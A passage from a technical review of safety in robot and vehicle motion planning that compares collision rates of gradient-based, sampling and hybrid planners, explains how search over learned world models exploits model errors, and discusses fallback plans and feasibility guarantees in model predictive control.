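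The conventional controller's largest distance from a gate centre in each flight had a median of 17.9 cm in simulation and 30.7 cm in reality. The controller exceeded the 30 cm margin in four of its six completed real flights but in none of its 92 completed simulated runs. The new controller's median fell slightly, from 24.5 cm in simulation to 22.1 cm in reality, and all six of its completed real flights stayed within the margin.

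### Collisions with gradients, sampling and both

Didier and colleagues compared gradient-based and sampling planners by the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision. In their first test, a car with a simple motion model drove through a field of obstacles between 100 random pairs of start and goal points. The other two tests used a race track with 50 random obstacle layouts, first with the same simple model and then with a more realistic one that includes tyre slip.

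The SQP planner treats obstacles as soft constraints and reuses its previous plan when it doesn't find a feasible one. It collided in 71% of 100 runs in the obstacle field (95% confidence interval about 61% to 79%). The researchers attribute the collisions to local optima and numerical infeasibility.

Some of the sampling planners used values computed before the test with a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For each state of the car, this method gives the worst constraint value the car would reach even with the best possible driving, so a positive value means that a violation is unavoidable. In the narrow street, a car 24 m from the van at 20 m/s already has a positive value, although it hasn't broken a constraint yet. A filter based on these values can replace any sampled action that would lead to a state with a positive value. The calculation took about 20 minutes for each environment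 on a fast graphics card. The eight-dimensional model with tyre slip needed too much computation, so the planners for that model used the simple model's values as a penalty.

The hybrid planner runs MPPI first and SQP second. Section by section, the researchers switched three links between the two on and off:

- Start: SQP begins from the MPPI plan instead of the shifted previous plan.
- Target: SQP is penalized for moving away from the MPPI plan.
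- Centre: MPPI draws its next samples around the SQP plan.

The table gives the share of runs with a collision:

| Planner | Obstacle field | Race, simple model | Race, tyre slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQP alone | 71% | 68% | 58% |
| MPPI with reachability penalty | not reported | not reported | 38% |
| MPPI with reachability filter | 0% | 4% | not reported |
| Hybrid: target | 55% | 0% | 26% |
| Hybrid: target and centre | 34% | 2% | 8% |
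| Hybrid: start | 15% | 0% | 46% |
| Hybrid: start and centre | 9% | 0% | 42% |
| Hybrid: start and target | 43% | 0% | 8% |
| Hybrid: all three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling with the reachability filter clearly beat SQP in the two tests that compared them. MPPI's 38% collision rate in the last column is less impressive, because MPPI never completed a lap and ran out of time in the other 62% of runs. A planner that drives slowly or stops can have a low collision rate without being useful, so a collision rate should always come with a success rate. In the obstacle field, the filtered MPPI planner reached the goal in 91% of runs and the full hybrid in 96%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

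In the obstacle field, a better starting guess alone reduced SQP's collisions from 71% to 15%, which supports the view that the guess was SQP's main problem there. In the race with tyre slip, the same change only reduced collisions from 58% to 46%, probably because the few samples rarely contained a good plan for the more complex car. Links can also interfere with each other. In the obstacle field, adding the target to the better starting guess raised collisions from 15% to 43%.

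Only the version with all three links had no collisions in any test. In the race with the simple model, however, it took 5.3 seconds per lap, and the researchers preferred the version with only the start and centre links, which took 3.9. Choosing the best version after seeing its results makes those results look better than they would in a new test. Even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate could still be 3%, and with none in 50 it could be about 6%. Every hybrid version also uses the reachability values, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from them.

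SQP performed well when it got through the obstacle field. On the runs that all the planners completed, its average cost was 4% above the hybrid's, while the filtered MPPI planner's was 55% above. These averages cover at most the 26 runs in which SQP succeeded, which were probably among the easiest.

The hybrid also needs more computing time. In a real-time simulation with 40 plans a second, or 25 ms per plan, it took 20.4 ms on average and 28.3 ms at most, so at least one of the 1,000 measured plans was late. The car still drove ten laps in a row without a collision on the one layout tested, where MPPI and SQP each collided when used alone.

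### Sampling with thirty rollouts

The highest collision rates come from a test by Yin and colleagues in which the planners had little time to compute. The simulated race car aimed for 12 m/s, and each planner used only 30 samples of 15 steps so that it could run on a laptop's ordinary processor:

| Planner | Crashed | Touched the boundary | Plans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 100% | 100% | 88 |
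| MPPI | 98% | 100% | 130 |
| MPPI with a simple barrier function | 46% | 70% | 107 |
| MPPI with a learned barrier function and resampling | 4% | 6% | 74 |

The last row shows the researchers' own planner. Its barrier function is a neural network that estimates the worst constraint value the car would later reach under a given backup controller, so it can detect dangers beyond the planning horizon. The researchers did not verify the network, and they note that the usual guarantees of barrier functions may not hold for an approximation.

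Resampling deals with the shortage of feasible samples by moving each rollout that has just broken the constraint to the current state of a randomly chosen safe one. In the earlier example of a narrow gap, only about one sample in 1,000 was still feasible after ten steps. With resampling, all 1,000 rollouts can continue from safe states at every step. If no safe rollout is left, the planner relies on a penalty for violations.

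In a separate test with 100 trials, MPPI with the simple barrier function had the same collision rate with 40 samples and resampling as with 190 samples and no resampling. With 50 samples, resampling reduced the collision rate by 74%. The poor results of the basic planners therefore seem to depend partly on the small number of samples, and don't seem to apply to sampling planners in general.

Yin and colleagues also tested the planners on a physical car on a dirt track. In one experiment, they reversed the sign of the safety cost, which rewarded the car for entering unsafe states. Ordinary MPPI steered straight for the nearest boundary, and the version with the simple barrier function crashed at the first turn. Their own planner drove ten laps without a collision, though it wobbled towards the boundary. The experiment shows that a separate constraint can protect against a badly chosen cost,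 but it does not provide an estimate of the failure rate.

Parwana and colleagues tested their barrier-based planner in 100 simulated trials with each of five robot models, and none of the 500 trials was unsafe. Depending on the model, the robot succeeded in 87 to 100% of the trials, more than with four other versions of MPPI designed for safety. If the risk of an unsafe trial were the same for all five models, its 95% upper confidence limit would be about 0.6%. For any single model, the limit is about 3%.

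### Why the rates differ so much

The 0.58% and 100% rates differ partly because the first is a share of solves and the second a share of runs. Rates per run also depend heavily on how hard the test is. Yin and colleagues chose a target speed of 12 m/s, while earlier studies they cite used at most 8 or 9 m/s. Researchers have a reason to choose hard tests, because a test in which no planner collides can't show that one is better than another.

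Small changes to a planner's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Didier and colleagues shortened the horizon of one version of their hybrid in the race with the simple model. The car never collided at horizons of 1, 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2 seconds, and it collided once in 50 runs at 0.5 seconds, probably by chance. At 0.1 seconds, it collided in 38% of runs. The horizon became too short for the track somewhere between 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, which a test at only one of these settings would have missed.

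Another problem is that researchers who propose a new method usually set up the older methods they compare it with. For example, the rival planner that left the road in 26% of scenes was a version that Hajieghrary and colleagues built themselves and gave a simplified route. They say that a route based on the full road map would fix the problem. The 71% collision rate for SQP was likewise measured with one way of writing the obstacles, one choice of starting guess and one fallback. Gradient-based planners did much better in the driving test by Hajieghrary and colleagues and in the races by Numerow and colleagues. Guevara and colleagues made their comparison fairer by tuning both controllers with the same automatic procedure.

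Most of these results also come from simulation. The simulator in the driving test gave the controller the exact position of every vehicle and left out steering and brake delays. Among the studies discussed here, only Guevara and colleagues ran enough physical trials to show a failure rate at all, and their 18 flights are too few to estimate it precisely.

These numbers can't be combined into a general violation rate for planners. The tests use different vehicles, thresholds and units, and the researchers selected the conditions instead of sampling them from everyday use. None of the studies includes records from a fleet of vehicles or robots in ordinary service. An engineer who needs a rate for a particular planner has to measure it with that planner's settings, on the computer that will run it, and in conditions drawn from its intended use.

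## Planning with a learned model: when longer search makes plans worse

Most of the planners in the tests above used equations of motion that an engineer wrote. A planner can also use a world model learned from recorded runs, and a thorough search can then cause violations by itself. The planner looks for plans with a low predicted cost, and some plans have one only because the model's prediction is wrong.

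### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Suppose a learned model replaces f in the car's planner. When it predicts how close a plan comes to the van, its error follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The planner samples 300 plans, all of which would really pass the van at 2.4 m. They break the 3 m rule by 0.6 m, or two standard deviations. A plan looks safe if the model overestimates its distance by at least 0.6 m, which happens 2.3% of the time:

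```
expected number of plans that look safe   =  300 × 0.023   ≈  7
chance that no plan looks safe            =  0.977^300     ≈  0.1%
chance that at least one looks safe       ≈  99.9%
```

A planner that rejects infeasible samples keeps exactly these seven. On average, the safest-looking of the 300 appears to pass the van at about 3.26 m. An engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen plans would find no bias, because the bias appears only in the plans the planner selects.

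Having good plans among the candidates doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 150 plans would really pass the van at 3.6 m and the other 150 at 2.4 m. About 147 of the first group and 3 of the second look safe, so only about 2% of the plans that look safe are bad. But a path that passes close to the van is usually shorter. If every bad plan has a lower task cost than every good one, the planner chooses a bad plan whenever at least one looks safe, which happens in 97% of searches.

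The lowest of several estimated costs tends to be too low, even if each estimate is right on average. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. If two plans each have a true cost of 10, and each is independently estimated at 9 or 11 with equal probability, the lower estimate averages 9.5. With more plans, the lowest estimate falls further below the true cost on average.

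The 99.9% figure assumes that the errors of the 300 plans are independent. If all the plans share a single error, the chance that at least one looks safe falls to 2.3%, but whenever one does, all 300 do. If half of the error variance is shared, the chance is about 52%. The expected number of bad plans that look safe is about seven in all three cases.

Real model errors are partly shared between plans, because similar plans lead to similar states. Drawing new samples doesn't remove a shared error, and the next plan, a tenth of a second later, will probably contain it too. In CEM, refitting to the elites makes this worse. If a few elites rank highly because of a model error, the next round draws more samples near them, where the model is likely to be wrong in the same way.

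### Executing the plan after every round

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how much damage this does in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* They tested three publicly released world models: DINO-WM (also used in the TierCEM experiments), LeWM and JEPA-WM. Each model turns a camera image into abstract features and predicts how these features change after a block of five actions. The planner minimizes the distance between the predicted final features and the features of a goal image.

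In the main test by Tian and colleagues, called Wall, an agent had to move from one room to another through a door. In each of 30 rounds, CEM drew 300 plans of 25 actions and refitted its distribution to the best 30. A normal test would execute only the final mean, but they executed the mean after every round, always from the same starting state in a simulator, so they could compare each mean plan's predicted cost with its true cost.

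On 148 Wall problems with DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, while the true cost began to rise after round 11. Tripling the samples per round raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 45%, which was not a significant gain.

In the paper, an adversarial plan is one that the model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples in image recognition, where an optimizer can adjust a picture until a classifier labels it a cat, even though no person would see one. In the paper's illustration, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to "tabby cat" for a mosaic of coloured blocks.

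The adversarial rate of a planner is the share of the problems solved by the plan of at least one round that the final plan fails. On Wall, the plan of some round solved 122 of the 148 problems, and the final plan failed 64 of these, a rate of 52%. The table gives the rate for all thirteen combinations in the study, and the success rate of the final plan with and without a repair described below:

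| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success, planner alone | Success with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
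| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and in Reacher, a jointed arm moves to a target. TwoRoom is another task with a door, PushT is the block-pushing task from the TierCEM tests, and PointMaze is a maze. The two 0% rates come from 46 and 50 solved problems, so the true rates could be as high as about 6%.

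The adversarial rate probably overstates the effect somewhat. The search has thirty chances to solve a problem and the final plan has only one, so a plan that ends near the edge of the success zone can succeed in one round and fail in the next by chance. On Cube with CEM, at least one round produced a successful plan for 76% of the problems, but no single round solved more than 68%, and the final plan solved 64%. Tian and colleagues also report that the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful plan on every problem where they could compare the two. This is weak evidence, because the predicted cost falls during almost any search.

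Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from a single CEM round and compared the differences in predicted cost with the differences in true cost. On Wall, 85% of a predicted difference appeared in the true cost in round 10, but only 44% did in round 20, so by then CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

They also found the error that the planner exploited on Wall. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored position labels it moves only one. The model learned both and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. When the researchers fine-tuned DINO-WM on corrected labels, CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. The same fine-tuning with the original labels hardly helped. The original model's prediction error on held-out data was normal, so this standard check did not reveal the problem.

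### Reading the actions back

One remedy is to forbid actions outside the range of the training data. This reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% on Wall. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16% because only 3% of the planned actions were out of range. The rest were within range, but the model wrongly predicted the result of combining them.

A planner can also reject plans whose predicted states look unusual. Tian and colleagues tested several such novelty scores on the plans that CEM produced after first solving a problem. They measured how often a failed plan was scored as more unusual than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. Scores based on the model's predictions reached at most 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. The search has already selected plans whose predicted final state resembles the goal, so that state looks realistic whether or not the plan works.

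Tian and colleagues' own repair uses the plan's actions as well as its predicted states. They trained a small network on recorded data to estimate the actions that led from one state to the next. During planning, the network estimates actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions differ from these estimates. They call this the round-trip check.

The network can recover only the sum of the five actions in a block. On a task like TwoRoom, the blocks (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 2, 1, 3) both add up to 10 and lead to the same state, so nothing in the two states distinguishes them. A network that estimated the sum explained 96% of its variation in held-out data, and one that estimated the individual actions did no better than always answering with the average. The penalized cost is therefore:

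```
cost  =  predicted cost  +  λ × average over blocks of (sum read back − planned sum)²
```

Suppose the actions of a block add up to 10, but the predicted states match a move that a sum of 6 produces in the training data. The penalty for the block is then proportional to (10 − 6)² = 16. A genuine plan ranks above an adversarial one if the difference between their penalties is larger than the cost advantage that the model wrongly gives the adversarial plan. The program recomputes the penalty weight λ in each round so that the penalty has a similar influence on the ranking whatever the scale of the cost.

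On Wall, the check reduced CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, nearly doubled its success rate, and added only 0.2% to the planning time. Stopping CEM at its best round gave a success rate of only 56%. The researchers didn't need to know about the label error, but the check can't remove it.

However, the check is not useful as a default setting, because it lowered the success rate in five of the six combinations with an adversarial rate of 8% or less. Tian and colleagues advise running the adversarial-rate test first, on about 50 problems, and adding the check only where the rate is high. Reacher improved only slightly, probably because the effects of joint torques don't simply add up within a block.

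Replanning hides much of the problem. The released test for Wall stops each search after ten rounds, just before the plans get worse, and lets the agent plan again. With two plans per problem, CEM alone reached 88% success and CEM with the check reached 89%. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

### What gradients add

Since a learned model is a neural network, a program can compute how the model's output changes with each action and improve a plan by gradient descent. It starts with random actions, simulates them with the model, and changes each action slightly in the direction that reduces the predicted distance to the goal. This needs far fewer simulated runs than CEM but can lead more directly to actions whose results the model predicts wrongly.

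To see why, suppose the model's output depends on 10,000 features, and a small change in any one of them raises or lowers the output by the same amount. If every feature shifts by 0.001 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the output changes by about 0.1. If every feature instead shifts by 0.001 in the direction given by the gradient, the effects add up and the output changes by 10.

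Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared planning by gradient descent with CEM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. On 50 unseen PointMaze problems with DINO-WM, gradient descent steadily reduced the distance to the goal in the model but not in the simulator. With CEM, both distances fell together. The researchers concluded that CEM appears more robust to model error.

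Tian and colleagues' results agree with this for PointMaze, where CEM with the same model lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. On Wall, again with the same model, CEM lost half of the problems it had solved there. The robustness that Agrawal and colleagues observed therefore doesn't extend to every task.

The kind of error may explain the difference. Fazlyab and colleagues showed that MPPI approximately follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the problem, and CEM also averages over many samples. Averaging should remove errors that affect only a narrow range of plans, but not an error like the one on Wall, where the model misjudged the effect of every action. This explanation fits both studies, although neither tested it.

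Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of improving the model. In the first, they let the gradient planner make plans, ran these in the simulator and trained the model on the true outcomes. The second method needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it finds the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's prediction error. It then trains the model to predict the original next state in spite of this change, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes. The table gives success rates with replanning:

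| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Trained on planner's own runs | Trained on worst-case changes | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |

With worst-case training, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on all three tasks in about a tenth of the computing time. Training on the planner's own runs helped only on PointMaze and did not narrow the gap between model and simulator. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not make gradient planning work. This conclusion is broad, since they tested one way of adding data on three tasks, and label quality made a large difference to CEM on Wall. A model that learns to ignore larger changes also ignores real differences between actions, and worst-case training with large changes reduced performance.

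Gradients are even less reliable when the solver adjusts the predicted states along with the actions, as many of the solvers for the car do. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) took states far from the goal and moved each one slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in a single step while doing nothing.

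A solver's tolerance means something different in a learned feature space. With equations of motion, a 1 cm gap between a predicted state and the state the model computes is a 1 cm error. In a learned feature space, a gap that looks equally small can lie between a state far from the goal and one that appears to be next to it.

Psenka and colleagues prove that this sensitivity is hard to avoid. Any smooth cost function that is minimised only by plans that obey the model must depend on the model's gradients with respect to the states. Their planner, GRASP, adjusts both the states and the actions, but for most of the search it ignores these gradients and moves each state towards the model's prediction from the previous step. It adds random noise to the states to escape local optima and rewards progress towards the goal at every step. Because the resulting plan need not obey the model, GRASP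 regularly simulates the actions from the true starting state and takes a few ordinary gradient steps. It achieved success rates up to 10 percentage points higher than existing planners in less than half the computing time.

### From goal costs to constraint costs

All these studies measured whether a plan reached its goal, but the selection effect doesn't depend on what the cost represents, so it also applies to constraints. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, calls the resulting error cost underestimation, meaning that the designer specified the hazard but the model underestimates it. According to the survey, meeting a predicted cost limit therefore doesn't show that the model predicted the real cost correctly.

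A constraint can depend on two learned networks, one that predicts future features and one that estimates from them how safe the state is. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) points out that the resulting safety value contains the errors of both. The second network is often difficult to train because unsafe examples are rare. If 1% of the recorded steps are unsafe, a network that classifies every step as safe is right 99% of the time.

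Any error that lowers the predicted distance to the goal improves a plan's score, so the search favours ever larger errors. A hard constraint, by contrast, stops affecting the score once the plan appears feasible. This limits how far the search exaggerates safety, but the task cost still favours plans that pass close to the van, where a small error is enough to make an unsafe plan appear feasible. A missed goal is also easier to recover from than a collision, because an agent that stops on the wrong side of a wall can plan again, while a car that has hit the van can't undo the damage.

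Few studies directly compare the predicted and executed constraint cost of the same plans. The closest comparison is the TierCEM test, in which replacing the exact model with DINO-WM greatly increased the time inside the forbidden disk. Researchers could add a constraint to the test by Tian and colleagues, execute the plan after every round, and count the plans that broke the constraint even though the model had predicted they were feasible.

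In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) used a learned model to plan under constraints. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones, and the first violation ended the run. A network estimated the distance to the nearest hazard from the model's features. The planner required this distance, minus a safety buffer, to shrink by at most 5% per step, which is the barrier rule from the section on sampling.

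The solver was a close relative of SQP. When it started from a plan found by a small MPPI search, it broke constraints less often than MPPI and CEM, although these drew 128 times as many samples in the same time. The difference was not statistically significant. Without that starting plan, the solver was much less safe, as in Didier and colleagues' tests with cars.

The solver can also certify that a plan meets the constraints at every step and that no small change improves it. The certificate applies to the learned model, and Younger states that the planner enforces safety in that model, not in the environment. If the search found a plan for which the model's predictions are wrong, the certificate would still be correct for the model, but the robot could enter a hazard.

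To make the solver converge, Younger also limited how much each network's output can change when its input changes. Such a limit could reduce the sensitivity that Psenka and colleagues found. If a change in the state can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per step, a shift of 0.1 changes the prediction ten steps later by at most 0.62. But a strict limit makes it harder for the network to fit the real motion, and it doesn't correct errors learned from the data.

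### Setting the cost limit

The choice of cost threshold can cause as many violations as the model does. Constrained CEM keeps only plans whose predicted cost is below a fixed threshold. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) note that this treats the predicted costs as exact. They planned three steps ahead in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks where each unsafe step has a cost. With a threshold of 1 per plan, the robot can make about one violation every three steps, or about 70 in a run of 200 steps, while every plan satisfies the threshold. Much lower thresholds kept the robot safe but made it perform poorly.

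Their own planner, SPOWL, sets the limit relative to a second controller, a neural network trained to be cautious. In each planning step, it simulates several plans from this controller, averages their predicted reward and cost, and keeps only sampled plans with at least that reward and at most that cost. It executes the planned action only if the model's long-term estimates of reward and cost are no worse than for the cautious action, and otherwise executes the cautious action.

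A relative limit has an advantage over a fixed one when the model makes the same error on every plan. If the model underestimates every plan's cost by 2, a plan with a true cost of 3 has a predicted cost of 1 and passes a fixed threshold of 1.5, but its rank among the cautious plans doesn't change. A relative limit doesn't protect against an error that affects only the chosen plan, and it is only as strict as the cautious controller.

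SPOWL's safety estimates also depend on how it combines the outputs of its networks, which come in groups of five called ensembles. For rewards, it is common to use the lowest of several estimates to counteract the selection effect. For costs, however, the lowest estimate is the most optimistic, and with five independent estimates it is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low. Latyshev and colleagues found that using the minimum led to dangerous violations, while the maximum overestimated the costs and made the solutions worse, so they used the average.

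They compared SPOWL with two other systems that plan with a learned model. TD-MPC2 ignores costs, and SafeDreamer uses constrained CEM. The table gives the average cost and reward per run after five million training steps for three of the seven tasks:

| Task | SPOWL: cost, reward | SafeDreamer: cost, reward | TD-MPC2: cost, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, fewer hazards | 1.5, 26.9 | 10.3, 12.0 | 52.3, 27.5 |
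| Point robot, more hazards | 4.8, 13.7 | 0, 5.2 | 179.0, 27.4 |
| Car robot, fewer hazards | 1.0, 31.3 | 0, 6.6 | 51.2, 34.8 |

SPOWL kept costs low and gave up less reward than SafeDreamer, but it still violated constraints on all seven tasks. These costs were measured during execution, and without the predicted costs of the same plans, we can't tell how many violations came from optimistic predictions and how many from the limit itself.

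### Worst case over an ensemble

An ensemble can also make the planner cautious by letting the most pessimistic member decide. In the van example, suppose five models judge each plan and it counts as safe only if all five agree. The protection depends on whether the models make the same mistakes:

| Errors of the five models | Chance that one bad plan looks safe to all five |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 160 million |
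| Half of the variance shared | 1 in 2,900 |
| Identical | 1 in 44 |

In the middle case, a search over 300 bad plans with otherwise independent errors still finds one that passes about 10% of the time.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced an early planner of this kind in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*. They trained four or five networks on different subsets of the data. At each predicted step, the planner uses the highest cost that any network predicts. Like constrained CEM, it puts feasibility first when selecting elites.

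During the first 10,000 training steps of the easiest task, the planner broke constraints 16 times on average, compared with 184 for a CEM planner that added a penalty to the cost. On the three other tasks, the counts were 231 against 746, 7 against 104, and 96 against 578. Both planners used the ensemble, but they differed in how they selected elites as well as in how they combined the predicted costs. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the selection, because unsafe samples among the elites pull CEM's mean towards unsafe actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the worst-case rule contributed.

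Tian and colleagues tested a related defence on Wall, penalizing plans on which the released model and four retrained ones disagreed. This raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. The ensemble may have helped less because its members can learn the same wrong position labels and then make the same wrong prediction.

### Adjusting to observed errors

A planner can also measure its model's errors while the robot moves, by comparing the predicted state with the one the sensors report after each step. In *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, Yoon and Kim (2026) use a running average of this difference to make MPPI more cautious. When this average grows, RC-MPPI enlarges the safety margin, raises the penalty for violations, samples closer to the previous plan and raises the temperature.

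The higher temperature directly weakens the selection effect. Suppose two plans have true costs of 10 and 11, but the model underestimates the second by 2 and predicts 9. At a temperature of 1, the error raises the second plan's weight from 27% to 73%. At a temperature of 5, the weight rises only from 45% to 55%. However, a higher temperature moves the result closer to a plain average of the plans, which is dangerous if some pass the van on one side and some on the other. Sampling closer to the previous plan reduces this risk if that plan already passes on one side.

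The proof uses a margin that grows quickly with the horizon. If an error in the car's position can grow by 5% per step and each new residual has a weight of 0.2 in the running average, the formula for forty steps gives:

```
(1.05^40 − 1) / 0.05      ≈  121
121 / 0.2                 ≈  604
margin for a 1 cm residual  =  604 × 0.01 m  ≈  6 m
```

A 6 m margin on top of the 3 m rule would block most roads. For practical use, Yoon and Kim suggest adding a tuned multiple of the residual to the obstacle's radius, up to a fixed maximum. Once the maximum applies, the margin can be smaller than the proof requires.

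The proof also assumes that the model's error doesn't grow during the planning horizon. This is doubtful when search causes the error. The residual measures how well the model predicted the results of the actions the robot took, while the planner compares hundreds of others. If one of them leads to states where the model is much less accurate, the residual stays small until the robot gets there. *RC-MPPI* was tested only in simulation, on a point mass and a two-joint arm, where it improved safety margins and success rates over ordinary MPPI. It's still unclear how well it would work with a learned world model.

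*When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the same idea to learned world models. Errors in such a model can make a safety filter overconfident in unsafe regions, so the method estimates the model's error from new observations and corrects the filter's safety values. It also needs an observation before it can correct an error, so it can miss errors that appear only in a candidate plan.

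## Checking a plan before acting on it

A solver may simulate thousands of plans and still not find a feasible one, but checking a single plan takes only one simulation. If MPPI draws 1,000 plans of forty steps for the car, it evaluates the model 40,000 times. A program that simulates only the finished plan evaluates the model 400 times, even with steps of 0.01 s instead of 0.1 s. This is little enough computation to check every plan before the car acts on it, whichever solver produced the plan.

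The finer step also removes most of the violations between time steps, because at 20 m/s the car moves only 20 cm between checks instead of 2 m.

### Solve, check, execute

With such a check, each control step looks like this:

```
1. measure the state
2. ask the solver for a new plan, with a time limit
3. simulate the plan's actions from the measured state in steps of 0.01 s
4. if g ≤ 0 throughout and the car can stay safe after the plan ends:
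       store the plan and execute its first action
5. otherwise, or if no plan arrives in time:
       execute the fallback
```

The program should simulate the actions instead of reading the states that the solver returns with them, because those states may not match the actions if the solver stopped early. It should also prepare the fallback before the solver starts, so that the car still has an action if the solve is late.

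### Why the old plan is enough

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and must not cross a line 30 m ahead. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m and 2 s to stop. One feasible plan is to cruise for 2 s, covering 20 m, and then brake for 2 s, stopping exactly at the line.

A tenth of a second later, the program can construct another feasible plan without a solver. It drops the action that the car has just executed and adds a safe one at the end:

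```
plan now:          u(0), u(1), u(2), ..., u(39)
plan next step:          u(1), u(2), ..., u(39), hold the brake
```

The car passes through the same positions as before and then stands still at the line. The program can repeat this at every later step, so the car stops in time even if the solver never returns another plan.

The construction works because the plan ends at a standstill. Without that condition, a plan with a short horizon can be feasible even when the car can no longer stop, as in the narrow street.

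The usual proofs that an MPC controller brings a system to its target assume that the solver finds the exact global optimum in time. In *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999) gave conditions they considered mild under which a controller doesn't need the optimum. They also presented two schemes guaranteed to be stable if the controller starts with a feasible solution.

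Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, describe a loop of this kind in detail. The solver starts from the shifted plan and may return any feasible plan that costs no more. If it finds none, it returns the shifted plan itself. Each plan must end in a region around the target where a known control law keeps the system inside the region. The cost of the final state, F, must also fall by at least the cost of each step taken there. The cost of the shifted plan is then:

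```
new cost  =  old cost − ℓ(first step) + [ℓ(added step) + F(new end) − F(old end)]
          ≤  old cost − ℓ(first step)
```

If the old plan costs 50 and its first step costs 3, the next plan costs at most 47. The total can't fall below zero, so the cost of each step must shrink towards zero, and the system approaches the target. This argument holds even if the solver never improves on the old plan, whereas Liao-McPherson and colleagues require the solver to reduce its error by some factor at every control step.

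The shifted plan is enough to keep the system within its constraints, but getting it to its target depends on the rule about cost. Without that rule, a car that may end its plans at a standstill anywhere can obey every constraint and never get there.

Some planners use move-blocking, which holds each action for several time steps to reduce the number of variables. Shifting such a plan by one step breaks the pattern, so the solver may be unable to represent the shifted plan. *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking* (2021) adds move-blocking to the same framework while preserving recursive feasibility.

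### What the argument assumes

The program needs a feasible plan to start with. A parked car can use the plan of staying parked. A quadrotor whose planner is switched on in flight, or a car whose old plan is no longer feasible because of a new obstacle, has to find one under time pressure.

The argument also assumes an exact model. If the car can really brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and ends up 2.5 m past the line. The program would detect the error only after braking began, when no better action was left. A cautious designer would plan with 4 m/s² even if the brakes can usually deliver 5, which leaves 2.5 m in reserve.

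Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, prove that stability still holds if disturbances and measurement errors are small enough. With hard constraints on the state, they need an extra continuity assumption, which Allan and colleagues describe as requiring that, after a small push, a small change is enough to make the old plan feasible again. This assumption fails if the old plan goes through a gap exactly as wide as the car and the only other feasible route is on the far side of the van.

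Allan and colleagues avoid the assumption by softening the state constraints with exact penalties, but a disturbance may then cause the car to break a constraint. Numerow and colleagues, who also soften the track boundary, state that such violations are proportional to the disturbance. However, Allan and colleagues cite an earlier result that some nonlinear MPC controllers are stable with an exact model but become unstable under arbitrarily small disturbances.

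The safe way to end a plan depends on the machine and the place. A car can usually stop safely, but not on a level crossing. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its plans would have to end in something like a holding pattern.

Finally, the surroundings must not change in a way that invalidates the old plan. Suppose a pedestrian walks at up to 2 m/s and the planner forbids every place he could reach. The places he could reach two seconds from now form a circle with a radius of 4 m. A tenth of a second later, he has moved at most 0.2 m and the circle for that same instant has a radius of 3.8 m, so it lies inside the old one. A plan that avoided the old circles therefore also avoids the new ones.

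The circles grow with time and eventually reach a stationary car, so the designer has to accept that a pedestrian may walk into the stopped car. In a crowd, the circles can also block the road. The method doesn't help with a pedestrian who was hidden behind the van when the program made the plan.

### Fallbacks in practice

Many practical planners use simpler fallbacks. The quadrotor controller in *ISB-NMPC* briefly repeats its last valid command after a failed solve. If the failures persist, it discards its warm start and commands a level hover. *ISB-NMPC* states that this controller does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

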